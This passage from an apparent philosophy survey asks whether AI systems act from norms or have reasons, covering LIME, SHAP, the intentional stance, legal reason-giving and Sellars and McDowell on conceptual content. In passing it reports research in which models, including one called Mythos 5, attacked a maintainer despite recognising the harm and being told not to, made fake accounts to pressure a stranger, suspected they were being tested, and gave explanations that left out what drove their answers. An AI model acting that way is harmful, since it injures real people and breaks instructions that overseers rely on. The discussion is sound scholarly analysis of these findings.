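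The size of the gap also depends on what the researchers asked. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in circumstances where, when asked directly, they said that an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three. Järviniemi and colleagues note that all their evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, and that the models sometimes suspected, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

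### Whether an optimised system can respond to norms

A norm is a standard such as "do not assert what you have no evidence for". Two 2026 papers reach opposite conclusions about whether AI systems could ever be governed by norms, rather than just producing outputs that comply with them.

*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) starts from John Rawls's idea that citizens have a capacity to understand, apply and act from principles of justice. Acting from a principle is more than acting in accordance with it. A citizen who respects other people's rights only while it suits her acts in accordance with justice, but she will stop as soon as she has more to gain by violating them. The paper's key premise is that the difference depends on how robustly an agent is disposed to comply, not on what it feels. If so, an AI system without feelings could act from a principle. Researchers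 could test for this, for example by putting a system first in a majority and then in a minority, and checking whether it still complied when justice went against its interests.

The premise is too simple as it stands. Suppose an official would never take a bribe, but only because she is certain she would get caught. Her honesty is as robust as that certainty, but she isn't acting from a principle of honesty. Or suppose a model regularly proposes to cheat and a separate program blocks every proposal. The combined system never cheats, yet a norm of fairness plays no part in the model's choices. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar list this kind of blocking among the mechanisms that could fill the role of human motivation. They would do better to require that the principle itself explain the compliance. They come close to this when they suggest that researchers might look inside a model to find out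 whether principles of justice motivate its behavior. With that addition, the premise is plausible and doesn't require a human brain.

They claim that the best language models show considerable normative competence, but not that any current system fully has the capacity. Part of their evidence is that models can explain moral theories and identify what matters morally in new cases. The replay of the Mythos 5 episode weakens that evidence, because the model could identify what mattered when asked but continued the attack anyway. The replay does not affect their argument about what is possible in principle.

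Sarma argues that no system built on optimisation can respond to norms, however capable it becomes. In Sarma's view, an agent governed by norms must have some boundaries that it will not trade for anything else, and an alarm that halts its processing when one of them is threatened. The key premise is that every step and output of an optimised system is "exhaustively determined by maximizing an objective function". Such a system has a single scale of value, so it will give up 100 points for accuracy to gain 101 points for pleasing a user.

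The premise describes training much better than it describes a trained model in use. When a language model runs, its fixed weights give each possible next token a probability, and software picks one, often partly at random. The model does not normally calculate a reward or compare possible answers by how much approval they would win. Even when the software always picks the most probable token, it is maximising the probability of the next token, not approval.

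Training on a single scale also does not force a system to make trade-offs. Imagine that developers give a model 1 point for every reply that is helpful without revealing a patient's name, and 0 points for every other reply. The score is a single number, but a model that earned every point would never reveal a name, whatever a user offered in return. Real training does not fully achieve this, and users do find prompts that make models break their rules. Sarma infers from this that a trained refusal is "by definition" a weighted part of the reward function. But the fact that the reward function shaped the refusal during training does not make the refusal part of that function.

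Sarma makes a similar distinction to exempt human beings. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, but it produced creatures that follow their own internal logic and don't calculate how many descendants each action will bring. Optimisation could likewise produce a network's weights without those weights optimising anything. *Against Coercion* applies this point to language models, arguing that sceptics confuse the objective of training with the mechanism that training produces. Sarma might answer that training controls a network's weights far more closely than evolution controls a brain. That is probably true, but it is a difference of degree, and the argument was supposed to show that responding to norms is impossible.

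Sarma also treats the evidence unevenly. When a person fails to stop at a moral boundary, Sarma says that the person has the capacity to stop and did not use it, but takes a language model's failure to show that it has no such capacity. The failures alone cannot support both conclusions. A machine may also be capable of the alarm that Sarma requires. Sarma gives the example of an autopilot that keeps flying through contradictory instrument readings until a human pilot intervenes, but many real autopilots disconnect when their sensors disagree. These autopilots are still poor candidates for moral agency, which suggests that an alarm of this kind is not what separates agents from instruments.

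Even if the premise were true of some system, such as a program that searches for the action with the highest score, the conclusion would cover only norms that allow no trade-offs. Most reasons for belief can be weighed against each other. A doctor weighs the shape of a shadow against the patient's age and history, and a system that gave each of these its proper weight would be responding to evidence in the way that matters for a diagnosis. We would have to test a particular model to find out whether it also has boundaries that it will not trade. In the replay, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of the 25 runs despite an explicit instruction not to, so that instruction was not such a boundary. The instruction was in a summary of earlier work. Developers would usually put it in the task itself, where the model may follow it more reliably.

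## Whether explanation methods reveal a system's reasons

Engineers can find out what a system responds to by changing its inputs, but a doctor seeing a patient has no time to do this. Explanation methods are programs that run similar tests automatically and summarise the results for a single output. One of the best known is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. In their example, a model predicts from a patient's record that he has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as counting for the prediction, and the absence of fatigue as counting against it.

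LIME makes many altered copies of the record, for instance one without the headache, and runs each through the model. It then looks for a simple formula that gives roughly the same results. If f(z) is the model's score for a copy z, and g(z) is the formula's score, LIME looks for a short formula that makes

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

as small as possible. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that are more like the original record, so the formula has to be most accurate for patients similar to this one. With invented numbers, the result might be

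flu score = 0.20 + 0.35 × sneezing + 0.30 × headache − 0.10 × no fatigue,

where each item is 1 if it is true of the patient and 0 if it is not. This patient scores 0.75, and without the sneezing he would score 0.40.

If LIME's formula fits the model well for similar records, it is good evidence that the sneezing helped to cause the output. Sneezing is a reason for the doctor to suspect flu because flu makes some people sneeze, and that would be true even if the model ignored sneezing. The doctor learns from LIME whether the model relied on the sort of thing she would rely on herself. Calling sneezing the model's own reason adds the claim that the model in some sense treated it as counting in favour of flu.

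In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) regard LIME's explanations as rationalisations. In their example, a model rejects Steve's loan application, and LIME constructs a formula that gives the same result. The formula would have different weights for another applicant, Stacey, because a straight line cannot match a curve everywhere. This is true, but a doctor's reasons also vary from patient to patient. Sneezing supports a diagnosis of flu in a patient with a fever, and of hay fever in one whose eyes itch every May. Moreover, a mere rationalisation would only have to fit the bank's decision, whereas LIME's formula has to match the model on many altered versions of Steve's application, so engineers can discover that it is wrong.

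A related method, SHAP, divides the credit for an output among the model's inputs. Babic and colleagues explain it with a shared car ride, in which the passengers stand for the inputs. Alice would pay $10 to ride alone, Bob would pay $15, and together they pay $20. Alice adds $10 to the fare if she books first and $5 if she joins Bob, so her share is the average, $7.50. Bob's share is $12.50.

These shares do not always show what an output was based on. The lung classifier described earlier gives a score of 0.90 if a scan shows a lesion, a metal marker or both, and 0.10 if it shows neither. When a scan shows both, whichever feature is added first raises the score by 0.80 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a share of 0.40. Like the scores, these shares do not show whether the output was based on the lesion.

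### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. Taking the physical stance means applying the laws of physics to whatever it is made of. Taking the design stance means considering what its parts are for, as a mechanic does with a chainsaw. Taking the intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. Someone playing a chess computer can assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, and expect it to choose one of the best few moves. Nobody could beat the computer by calculating the flow of electrons through it. Dennett counts anything that people can usefully predict from the intentional stance as an intentional system, and sees little point in asking whether its beliefs are literal or metaphorical.

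Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, uses this idea to defend methods such as LIME. He argues that people can often judge whether a decision was justified from an explanation that is short, takes roughly the form of beliefs and goals, and predicts the system's behaviour. If a council bans tall buildings, residents who want to assess the ban need to know the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority. They would learn little from scans of the councillors' brains. People can check such an explanation by using it to predict other decisions, which should be possible if the considerations it cites really influenced the first one.

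One of Zerilli's examples is a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to tell wolves from huskies. LIME showed that the classifier relied on background snow, which the wolf pictures usually had. Zerilli puts this in the form of a belief: snow indicates a wolf, this picture has snow, so it shows a wolf. Anyone who knows about wolves can see that this is a bad reason, without knowing anything else about the network.

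Whether this defence works depends on which predictions an explanation has to get right. Zerilli imagines a model that scores prisoners by criminal history and age, which are both correlated with race, but does not take race as an input. An explanation that cited race might still predict the model's scores fairly well. Zerilli accepts that this explanation would be somewhat misleading but thinks it would still be valuable. It would help someone looking for unequal treatment of racial groups. But no prisoner's score would be based on race, since changing only the prisoner's race would not change the score. An explanation of what a system relied on therefore has to predict what happens when someone deliberately changes one input. LIME's formulas are at least meant to do this.

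Zerilli also overstates how easy prediction is. He cites a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid as showing that a person's age and number of previous convictions are enough to predict the scores of COMPAS, a tool that uses 137 facts. Dressel and Farid actually found that a formula using those two facts was about as accurate as COMPAS at predicting who would reoffend. Two predictors that are each right 65% of the time could in principle disagree about 70% of people, if they were never both wrong about the same person. So the formula's accuracy does not show that it explains COMPAS's scores.

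Zerilli also argues from parity that people should accept short explanations from machines, since they accept them from humans who do the same jobs, even though nobody can follow the workings of a brain. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) replies that people often give good reasons for a decision instead of the actual ones, and that this doesn't justify letting machines do the same. Zerilli's prediction check partly answers this objection, because good reasons that played no part in a decision would tend to predict badly. But he assumes that the systems are too simple to have deceptive motives. That was reasonable for a program that scores prisoners, but is much less so for a language model such as Mythos 5, which made fake accounts to pressure a stranger.

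### Disagreeing with a system

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a person who has to answer for a decision often needs the system's reasons before she makes it. In their example, Herbert, a personnel manager, reads ten job applications and puts April among the best three because of her strong qualifications. The company's ranking system, which a trustworthy watchdog has accredited, leaves her out of its top three without explanation. The system may be biased against Black women like April, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so Baum and colleagues conclude that his decision will be arbitrary whatever he does. They also argue that if he follows a biased recommendation, he is not morally responsible for discriminating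 against April, because he could not have known he was doing so.

"Arbitrary" is too strong if Herbert knows how often he and the system have been right. Suppose that, on the question of whether an applicant belongs in the top three, the system is right 80% of the time and Herbert 60%, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the system is right is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 73%.

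Herbert would then have a good reason to follow the system without knowing any of its reasons. Baum and colleagues concede that a track record can help, but point out that Herbert's record and the system's may be equally good, and that in hiring it is hard to tell who was right because the company never finds out how the people it rejected would have done. Their more convincing point is that Herbert couldn't tell from a good record whether he was discriminating against April.

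People also make poor use of track records, according to experiments reviewed in *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026). In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with help from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their first answer when the system disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort. Explanations might not have helped. Buijsman thinks that the explanations now available typically fall short of what people need to rely on a system appropriately.

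Baum and colleagues have a particular kind of explanation in mind. It would state which facts the system relied on, how much weight each had, and whether any fact cancelled another. They imagine that April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The bribe might count against hiring April, or it might only cancel the value of her degree, and Herbert could accept one of these and reject the other. To see why he might not be able to tell them apart, consider two invented systems:

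| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Points for a Yale degree | 30, or 0 if there was a bribe | 30 |
| Points for a bribe | −20 | −50 |
| April's score | −20 | −20 |
| Her score without the bribe | 30 | 30 |
| Her score with the bribe but no Yale degree | −20 | −50 |

An explanation that April would have scored 30 without the bribe is true of both systems, which differ only in the last row of the table. A simple weighted sum, such as LIME's flu formula, has no term for one fact cancelling another. It could match System A's three scores only by giving the degree no weight. It would then give 30 points to an applicant with neither a Yale degree nor a bribe, but System A gives that applicant none. Baum and colleagues regard LIME as a starting point. They propose using a simpler system that approximates the original in cases similar to the one in question, and to which people can properly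 attribute reasons.

In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend explaining a system's outputs by its reasons. They call the information the system relied on its "motivating reasons", in a deliberately loose sense that requires no awareness. Their defence starts from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well. Presumably the thought is that a system that keeps picking good employees must be responding to the facts that make people good employees. But a system can also perform well by relying on other facts. The pneumonia network in Zech and colleagues' study worked very well on X-rays from two hospital systems, partly because it had learned to tell the hospitals apart.

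### Graff's dilemma

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) argues, in reply to Zerilli and to Baum and colleagues, that explanation methods don't provide reasons under either of the two main families of theories of motivating reasons. One family is causal or dispositional, and the other is interpretive.

Causal and dispositional theories explain a person's reasons by the states that lead her to act. But someone who acts for a reason also takes it to count in favour of what she does, and Graff finds it unclear how the states of a black-box model could ground this normative attitude. Warren Quinn imagines a man who turns on every radio he sees without thinking there is anything good about doing so. A LIME formula for his behaviour would give "the radio is off" a large positive weight, and would look much like the formula for the flu model. So LIME's weights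 alone cannot show that a system takes anything to be a reason.

A system's other dispositions might show more. A doctor who takes sneezing as evidence of flu will give it less weight if she learns that the patient has hay fever, and none if she learns that the note about sneezing belongs to another patient's file. Nothing the man learns changes his urge to turn on radios in this way. Engineers could test whether a model's use of sneezing changes as the doctor's does. If it did, a dispositional theorist who denied that the model takes sneezing as evidence of flu would have to say what else the doctor's attitude involves. The theorist could answer that it requires awareness, but then the theory would no longer be purely dispositional. Graff's argument therefore seems right about simple classifiers and about what LIME can show, but it doesn't rule out that some system has the required dispositions.

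Researchers might also look for such attitudes inside a network. According to *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers has argued that people who study the internal workings of AI systems should describe those systems in terms of their goals and models of the world, though he admits that nobody yet has broad and reliable techniques for doing so. The paper suggests a first step based on a formal theory of reasons.

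Interpretive theories hold that a reason explanation makes sense of a decision by showing what was good about it from the decision-maker's perspective. The explainer must be able to answer further questions about why something mattered to the decision-maker, and must assume that the decision-maker's beliefs and concerns are recognisable. The sneezing mattered to the doctor because she knows flu can cause it and wants to find out what is making her patient ill. If someone asks why it mattered to the flu model, LIME can supply only the weight of 0.35. Zerilli admits that the goals of such systems are somewhat trivial, since a program that scores prisoners "wants" only to assign scores. The hospital does care about correct diagnoses, but if its concerns make the output look sensible, the explanation gives the hospital's reason for using the model.

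This argument is strong for classifiers but weaker for a chess computer, which one can describe as moving a knight to protect its queen, and protecting its queen in order to win. Winning is a recognisable concern, even if the computer has no others.

Unlike the flu model, language models can answer questions about why something matters. A language model that has diagnosed flu can explain how sneezing relates to the virus, why it is important to distinguish flu from pneumonia, and why the patient's age makes a difference. The concerns it expresses are familiar ones. But Graff requires the answers to be accurate, and the experiments on planted hints found that models often leave out what led to their answers. Mythos 5 could say why an attack on a real person would be wrong, but this concern did not guide what it did in the replay. So language models can give the kind of answers that interpretive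 theories call for, but researchers have to test case by case whether those answers are true of the models. In some cases they probably are. When Claude 3.5 Haiku cited preeclampsia to explain why it had asked about visual disturbances, the researchers found that the same diagnosis had helped to produce the question.

In a later dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff argues that no AI system that exists or may exist in the foreseeable future has moral reasons, because such systems do not share our "form of life". The phrase is Ludwig Wittgenstein's and refers roughly to the shared activities within which human words and judgements make sense. A language model has learned from an enormous record of those activities but has never been ill or owed anyone a favour. This may well limit what we can mean by saying that a model acted out of loyalty or gratitude. It is less clear that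 it matters for a diagnosis, where the concern is to get the answer right.

Graff also warns that talk of a system's reasons may lead users to expect too much of it and rely on it too heavily. This warning is plausible even if the dilemma fails. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) describes how people begin to take the intentional stance very early in life and can take it towards artificial systems. A user who reads "because of the sneezing" may imagine a colleague who has thought about the patient, although the phrase refers only to a weight in a formula.

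### Being bound by stated reasons

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, the philosopher Uwe Peters argues that people who give reasons for a decision often then regulate themselves so that their later thoughts and actions confirm the explanation. Suppose Herbert tells April that he turned her down for lack of experience, and the next week he likes an applicant with even less. He now has to reject that applicant too, find a relevant difference, or admit that he misled April. Peters concludes that human decision-making can be more transparent than an AI system's, even if both are equally hard to trace in detail.

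LIME produces its explanation after the model has run and changes nothing in the model, so the next applicant's score will be the same regardless of the explanation. A user accustomed to dealing with people may wrongly expect the system's later decisions to be consistent with its explanation.

Language models are an intermediate case. A reason that a model states early in a conversation can influence its later answers. But if Lucie's bank assesses each applicant in a separate conversation, the reason the model gave Lucie does not influence the next applicant's result. The bank could store the model's past reasons and include them in each new prompt, much as judges consult precedents. Researchers would then have to test whether the model followed those reasons.

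Regulation also affects only later decisions. If Herbert really rejected April because of her race, attending strictly to experience from then on would make his explanation a good guide to what he decides later, but it would still be false about his decision to reject April.

### Justifying a system without explaining it

Babic and colleagues think it is a mistake to search for a model's motivating reasons. In their view, explanation methods are supposed to provide motivating reasons but provide normative ones at most, and normative reasons are all that people need to justify using a system. They hold that people can trust a model if it is reliable and the way its use distributes benefits and harms can be ethically justified, even if nobody can explain its outputs. Doctors and patients rightly trust paracetamol, although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain.

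Babic and colleagues give two examples in which explanation would not help. Researchers at Stanford built a network that predicts whether a patient will die within 3 to 12 months. Explaining a prediction to the patient would not settle whether she should hear it at all. Other systems help decide who gets a donated organ, and the important question there is whether the resulting pattern of allocation is fair. Babic and colleagues also compare reviewing an algorithm to hearing an appeal. An appeal judge looks for errors and considers whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, but doesn't try to discover the trial judge's true motives.

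Peters (2024) is more hopeful about explanation methods, arguing in *Living with Uncertainty* that they can provide public reasons that justify an opaque system's outputs in science. He suggests that some uncertainty about what caused an output is tolerable because conclusions in empirical science are always uncertain to some degree. The wolf classifier shows that LIME doesn't always provide even a normative reason, since the classifier relied on snow, which is no reason to think an animal is a wolf. LIME's list has to be combined with someone's knowledge of the subject before it can justify anything.

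Another of Babic and colleagues' examples counts against them. They imagine a simple, transparent program that allocates organs by fair criteria, except that it lowers a patient's chances if she drives a red sports car. They correctly use it to show that understanding a system is not enough for trusting it. But people would reject this program because they knew what it relied on. If it were opaque, there might be good normative reasons for nearly every allocation, and people might not notice that the cars had any effect.

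Babic and colleagues could reply that an audit would reveal it. Buijsman attributes a similar view to the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who holds that people can detect discrimination from the pattern of outcomes without an explanation of the model. This works for race and sex, which auditors know to check. An auditor is much less likely to compare outcomes by type of car unless a method like LIME has first flagged that feature.

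Motives can also matter when the outcome is defensible. Suppose there were good reasons to prefer three other applicants, but the system ranked April below them because she is Black. The ranking would have a normative justification, but the company would still have wronged her. The comparison with appeals supports the same conclusion, because a court would normally set aside even a well-argued judgment if it learned that the judge had taken a bribe.

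### What giving reasons does in law

Many of the demands for explanation come from lawmakers, who have proposed giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, ask what the law gains when officials and judges have to give reasons. They find four purposes:

1. It makes decisions better and more just, because people who expect to explain themselves take more care.
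2. It supports due process, since a person who knows the reasons for a decision can challenge it more effectively.
3. It respects human agency, both that of the person affected and that of the decision-maker.
4. It strengthens the decision-maker's authority, because people accept decisions more readily when they come with reasons.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that the explanations machines give to the people affected by their decisions serve only the fourth purpose, strengthening authority. Giving reasons works largely by influencing a human decision-maker, who may fear criticism or care what colleagues think, and here a machine has replaced that person. An explanation that only strengthens authority is dangerous because it can make people accept a decision even if the explanation misstates what the system relied on.

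LIME's explanations also lack the generality that legal reasons usually have. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues quote the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who observed that a person who gives a reason typically states a rule or principle broader than the decision. A judge who says that a contract is void because one party was a child commits the court to a view about other contracts with children. LIME's weights hold only for cases similar to the one it explains, and may differ for the next applicant.

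The finding applies best to systems that decide alone. When a system only advises Herbert, the duty to give reasons can still influence him as the human decision-maker. An explanation can also make a modest contribution to due process without a general rule. If it shows that a loan model counted three missed payments against Lucie, and she has never missed one, she can have the record corrected. In a related paper, *Lost in Translation* (2023), Wasserman Rozen and colleagues recognise that explanations have different objectives for different groups of people. But Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, shares their doubt about the legal right, arguing that the motives behind it call for explanations that are difficult or even impossible to get from automated systems.

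Buijsman proposes changing the system's role so that nobody has to explain its outputs. People would use opaque systems only in ways that let a person explain the final decision without mentioning the system, and would avoid uses in which the system largely makes the decision and a human merely checks it. Herbert might use one to check his shortlist for applicants he had overlooked, then read their applications and decide for himself. The reasons he gave April would be his own, and he could be held to them. The arrangement works less well if the system chooses which applications Herbert reads. He could then give honest and complete reasons for every decision he made, but he would have none for an applicant whose application he never saw.

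## Whether systems without language can stand in reason relations

An argument older than Graff's dilemma, which philosophers developed to explain human perception, implies that a system without language has no reasons for explanation methods to reveal. The scan classifier takes in the brightness of each point in an image and returns a score, but it cannot state, deny or infer anything. If only something with the form of a statement can be a reason, then nothing inside the classifier is a reason, and its score merely causes the doctor to believe something.

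The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A state can justify a belief only if it has conceptual content, which is content of the kind that someone can judge or believe.
2. The states of a system without language have no conceptual content.
3. Therefore, such a system's states can cause beliefs but cannot justify them.

The first premise comes mainly from Donald Davidson, who claimed that nothing counts as a reason for a belief except another belief, as Constantinescu reports in *Davidson's Coherentism*. Suppose a man burns his tongue and comes to believe that his soup is hot. On Davidson's view, the burning sensation causes the belief but is not his reason for it, because a sensation is neither true nor false and implies nothing. John McDowell, in *Mind and World*, also holds that only something conceptual can justify a belief, but he thinks that human experience is already conceptual.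 When someone sees that a cup is yellow, the experience has the content *that the cup is yellow*, so it can be a reason to believe that.

The second premise comes from Wilfrid Sellars's *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, a set of lectures from 1956.

### The myth of the given

Sellars's target was an idea he called the Myth of the Given. According to this idea, people get some knowledge simply by having experiences, this knowledge presupposes no other knowledge, and everything else they know about the world rests on it. Sellars points out that philosophers who thought this way tended to accept three claims that cannot all be true:

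- Anyone who senses something red thereby knows, without inference, that it is red.
- People do not have to learn how to sense red things.
- People do have to learn how to know that something is red, or that it has any other property.

If sensing red things is enough for knowing that they are red, and nobody has to learn to sense them, then nobody has to learn to know that they are red. That contradicts the third claim. Sellars keeps the third claim and gives up the first. A newborn can have a sensation of red, but the sensation isn't knowledge of any fact. To know that something is red, the baby needs the concept of red, and Sellars thinks it gets concepts only by learning a language. In his words, all awareness of sorts, resemblances and facts "is a linguistic affair".

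A trained classifier is not an obvious example of the myth, because it had to learn to sort scans. Sellars would object instead that it has learned too little. In his example, Jones says "This is green" when he looks at green things in good light. Other people can infer from his words that something green is there, which gives his report a kind of authority. But Sellars holds that the report expresses knowledge only if Jones himself recognises this authority, which requires him to know that his saying "This is green" is a reliable sign of something green.

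This may seem to make learning impossible, since Jones would need to know about his own reliability before he could know that anything was green. Sellars replies that Jones can now remember many occasions on which he said "This is green" and something green was there. He need not have known those facts at the time.

The classifier can meet the first of these conditions but not the second. A hospital may know that the label "tumour" is a reliable sign of a tumour, but the classifier has no information about its own record. So if Sellars is right, the classifier does not know that there is a tumour. The doctor's inference from the label to the tumour is still good, for the same reason that other people's inference from Jones's words to a green object is good even if Jones knows nothing about his own reliability.

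### Evidence that nobody has put into words

A simple objection to the first premise is that evidence only has to bear on whether something is true. Wood has no concepts, but eighty rings in a tree trunk are evidence that the tree is about eighty years old, and they would be evidence even if no one ever counted them.

A defender of the premise can fairly answer that the reason is the fact that there are eighty rings, not the wood itself, and that a sentence can state a fact. But then the premise doesn't count against the doctor's reason for suspecting a tumour, which is the fact that the classifier flagged the scan. She can state that fact and draw conclusions from it whether or not the classifier has any concepts. Similarly, if an engineer finds that one unit in the network is active mainly when a scan shows a lesion, the fact that the unit is active is evidence of a lesion for anyone who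 knows about it.

The negative argument therefore counts only against the idea that a system without language has reasons of its own. Davidson and McDowell were asking whether a person's experience can justify that same person's beliefs, and the corresponding question about the classifier is whether its inner states can justify its own output.

Even there, one common argument for the first premise fails. The argument is that the relation between sensations and beliefs is causal, and that the cause of a belief does not show that the belief is justified, so sensations cannot justify beliefs. This would follow only if the relation were *merely* causal. A car crash causes a photograph of the crash, but the photograph can also be accurate or inaccurate. If a state and a belief represent the world as being the same way, the belief is true whenever the state is accurate. So it matters whether a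 state can represent anything without concepts.

### Perception without concepts

Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, argues that perception can have nonconceptual content. An experience has such content if it represents the world correctly or incorrectly in a way that doesn't depend on the person's concepts. For example, someone who hears middle C and the F sharp above it played together can hear the interval as an augmented fourth or as a diminished fifth without knowing any music theory.

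Peacocke's most persuasive case is someone learning what a pyramid is from examples. Her experience of an example must make it rational for her to apply the concept *pyramid*, or she could not learn from it which things are pyramids. But the experience cannot already contain that concept, because then she would not need the lesson. So she must be able to see something as pyramid-shaped before she has the concept, and this experience must be able to justify her judgement that it is a pyramid.

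Peacocke also says that the step from such an experience to the judgement "That's a pyramid" is a good one because the judgement is true if the thing has the shape that the experience represents it as having. He compares this to a valid inference in logic, where the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion. The thinker doesn't have to know why the step is good in either case.

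McDowell objects that a rational person must be able to step back and ask whether an experience is a good reason for a belief, and he doesn't see how she could do so if the experience were not itself conceptual. Peacocke answers that she can ask, "Is something's looking that way a reason for judging that it's square?" The words "that way" express a concept, but what they refer to need not be conceptual. This answer seems right, because people can use concepts to examine things that contain none, as geologists do with rocks.

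Heck defended a similar view and distinguished two versions of it in *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"* (2000), then redrew the distinction in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*. On the "content view", perceptions and beliefs have different kinds of content. On the weaker "state view", they may have the same kind, but a person can be in a perceptual state without having the concepts she would need to believe what it represents. Heck points out that a popular argument, that people can see many more shades of colour than they have concepts for, supports only the state view.

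The state view is enough to cast doubt on the second premise. If the state view can be true of machines too, the classifier might be in a state with the content *that there is a tumour*, even though it lacks the concept of a tumour and could not believe that there was one. The doctor, who has the concept, could then believe exactly what the state represents.

But Peacocke and Heck are writing about conscious experience. Peacocke says that the nonconceptual ways things appear contribute to what an experience is like, and that they can entitle a thinker to a judgement because they are part of her conscious life. A scan classifier presumably has no conscious life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content*, Adrian Cussins suggested that networks of simple connected units are a natural counterpart to this sort of content. But he meant them as an account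 of the processing that underlies a person's experience. These arguments give good reason to think that a state can justify a belief without being conceptual. Whether it can do so without being conscious is a separate question, and reliabilists will be readier than Peacocke to say that it can.

### Animals that respond to reasons

Animals are another difficulty for the second premise. A deer that sees a wolf and runs acts sensibly, and it is natural to explain this by what the deer saw and wanted. McDowell (2018), in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, accepts this explanation. He agrees that the wolf's approach is a reason to run and that the deer responds to it, but he denies that the deer responds to it *as* a reason. To do that, the deer would have to step back from its urge to run, ask whether it ought to run, and act on the answer. McDowell thinks language makes this possible, because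 a creature that can state how things are can consider a circumstance without immediately reacting to it.

McDowell is willing to credit animals with purposes, beliefs and even knowledge of a kind, unlike Descartes, who held that they are mere automata. He thinks that the relation between reasons and what they support has "intelligible precursors" in animal life. He treats whether animals have concepts as largely a choice of terminology. Some philosophers say a deer's skilful escape shows that it has the concept of danger, and McDowell thinks they are using the word "concept" differently, not making a factual mistake. But he insists that creatures that can ask whether something is a reason differ from those that cannot.

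Other philosophers have argued that animals can be rational without being able to state their reasons. Susan Hurley argued that an animal can act for reasons in one setting even if it can't use the same abilities elsewhere. Cameron Buckner argues that animals can draw practical inferences without words, by judging how similar a situation is to others.

The scan classifier resembles these animals in being good at one task and useless at others, and in responding to new scans according to their similarity to old ones. But the comparison is weakest on the point that matters most for whether the classifier has reasons. Running makes sense for the deer because it has something to lose, whereas nothing makes the label "tumour" sensible from the classifier's own point of view. McDowell also thinks that only the most basic reasons for action have a counterpart in animal life, and that many reasons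 for belief have none. A classifier never acts on its own behalf, so any reasons it had would be more like reasons for belief.

Language seems to make a large difference to what AI systems can work out. *Language and Thought* (Rothschild 2025) argues that only systems with extensive training on language reason well across many subjects. Rothschild thinks this is because language leaves out so much detail. *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, the same as just over 30 seconds of very low-quality video, and it is much easier to predict what comes next in a description than in a film. This is evidence that language helps a system combine information about many things, but it does not show that a system limited to chest scans has nothing that counts in favour of its outputs. By Hurley's standard, such a system could have reasons within that narrow domain.

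### Content fixed from outside

Cappelen and Dever offer an account of how a system without language could have propositional content, which the second premise rules out. They ask what makes SmartCredit's output mean that Lucie is a high-risk borrower, and they think looking inside the network is the wrong way to answer this.

Cappelen and Dever start from Saul Kripke's account of how words refer. A child can use the word "zebra" to talk about zebras even if she believes they are a kind of fish, because someone once attached the word to those animals and a chain of speakers passed it on to her. SmartCredit never pointed at a high-risk borrower, and it has no intention to use a term as others use it, so Kripke's account does not apply to it directly. Cappelen and Dever therefore look for something in SmartCredit's history that plays a similar role. They propose that its training, which adjusted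 the network until its outputs matched the cases that people had labelled "high risk", connects the output to the property of being high risk.

They admit that the details are unsettled. Suppose a programmer called Pat labels thousands of past borrowers and wrongly marks three who repaid their loans, A, B and C, as high risk. If the output means whatever all the cases with that label have in common, it means "high risk, or else A, B or C", and SmartCredit makes no mistake in giving A a bad score. If the output means what Pat intended the label to indicate, it means "high risk", and A's bad score is an error. The second answer is better because it allows training data to contain mistakes. It makes the content depend on Pat, who has a language, but on Kripke's account the child's word "zebra" also depends on other people and still refers to zebras.

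If this is right, SmartCredit's output can stand in reason relations. The claim that Lucie is high risk rules out the claim that she is low risk and supports the claim that she will miss a payment. But the message in a fortune cookie also has meaning, and it gives no reason to expect anything. So although content makes it possible for an output to be justified, the output's reliability still has to be shown in the ways already described.

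Cappelen and Dever also leave two harder questions for later work. One is whether states inside the network that never appear as outputs have content. The other is whether SmartCredit can deny a loan for a reason, which is what Lucie most wants to know.

### Reasons vectors

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, by Levin Hornischer and Hannes Leitgeb, proposes a way to say what a single neuron in a network is a reason for. It builds on a theory of Leitgeb's that treats reasons for belief as something like forces. On this theory, reasons push a person's beliefs in certain directions, vary in strength, and add up or work against each other.

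To apply the theory, researchers choose a set of possible cases, for instance a thousand images with their correct labels. They run the network on each case and record a neuron's activation. The list of these activations is the neuron's *reasons vector*. A proposition, such as "the image shows a 3", is the set of cases in which it is true.

The vector then determines how to revise a set of probabilities. If b(wₖ) is the probability of case k before the revision, and xₖ is the neuron's activation in that case, the probability of a proposition A afterwards is

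[sum of e^(xₖ) · b(wₖ) over the cases where A is true] / [sum of e^(xₖ) · b(wₖ) over all cases].

The strength with which the neuron supports A is half the natural logarithm of the change in the odds:

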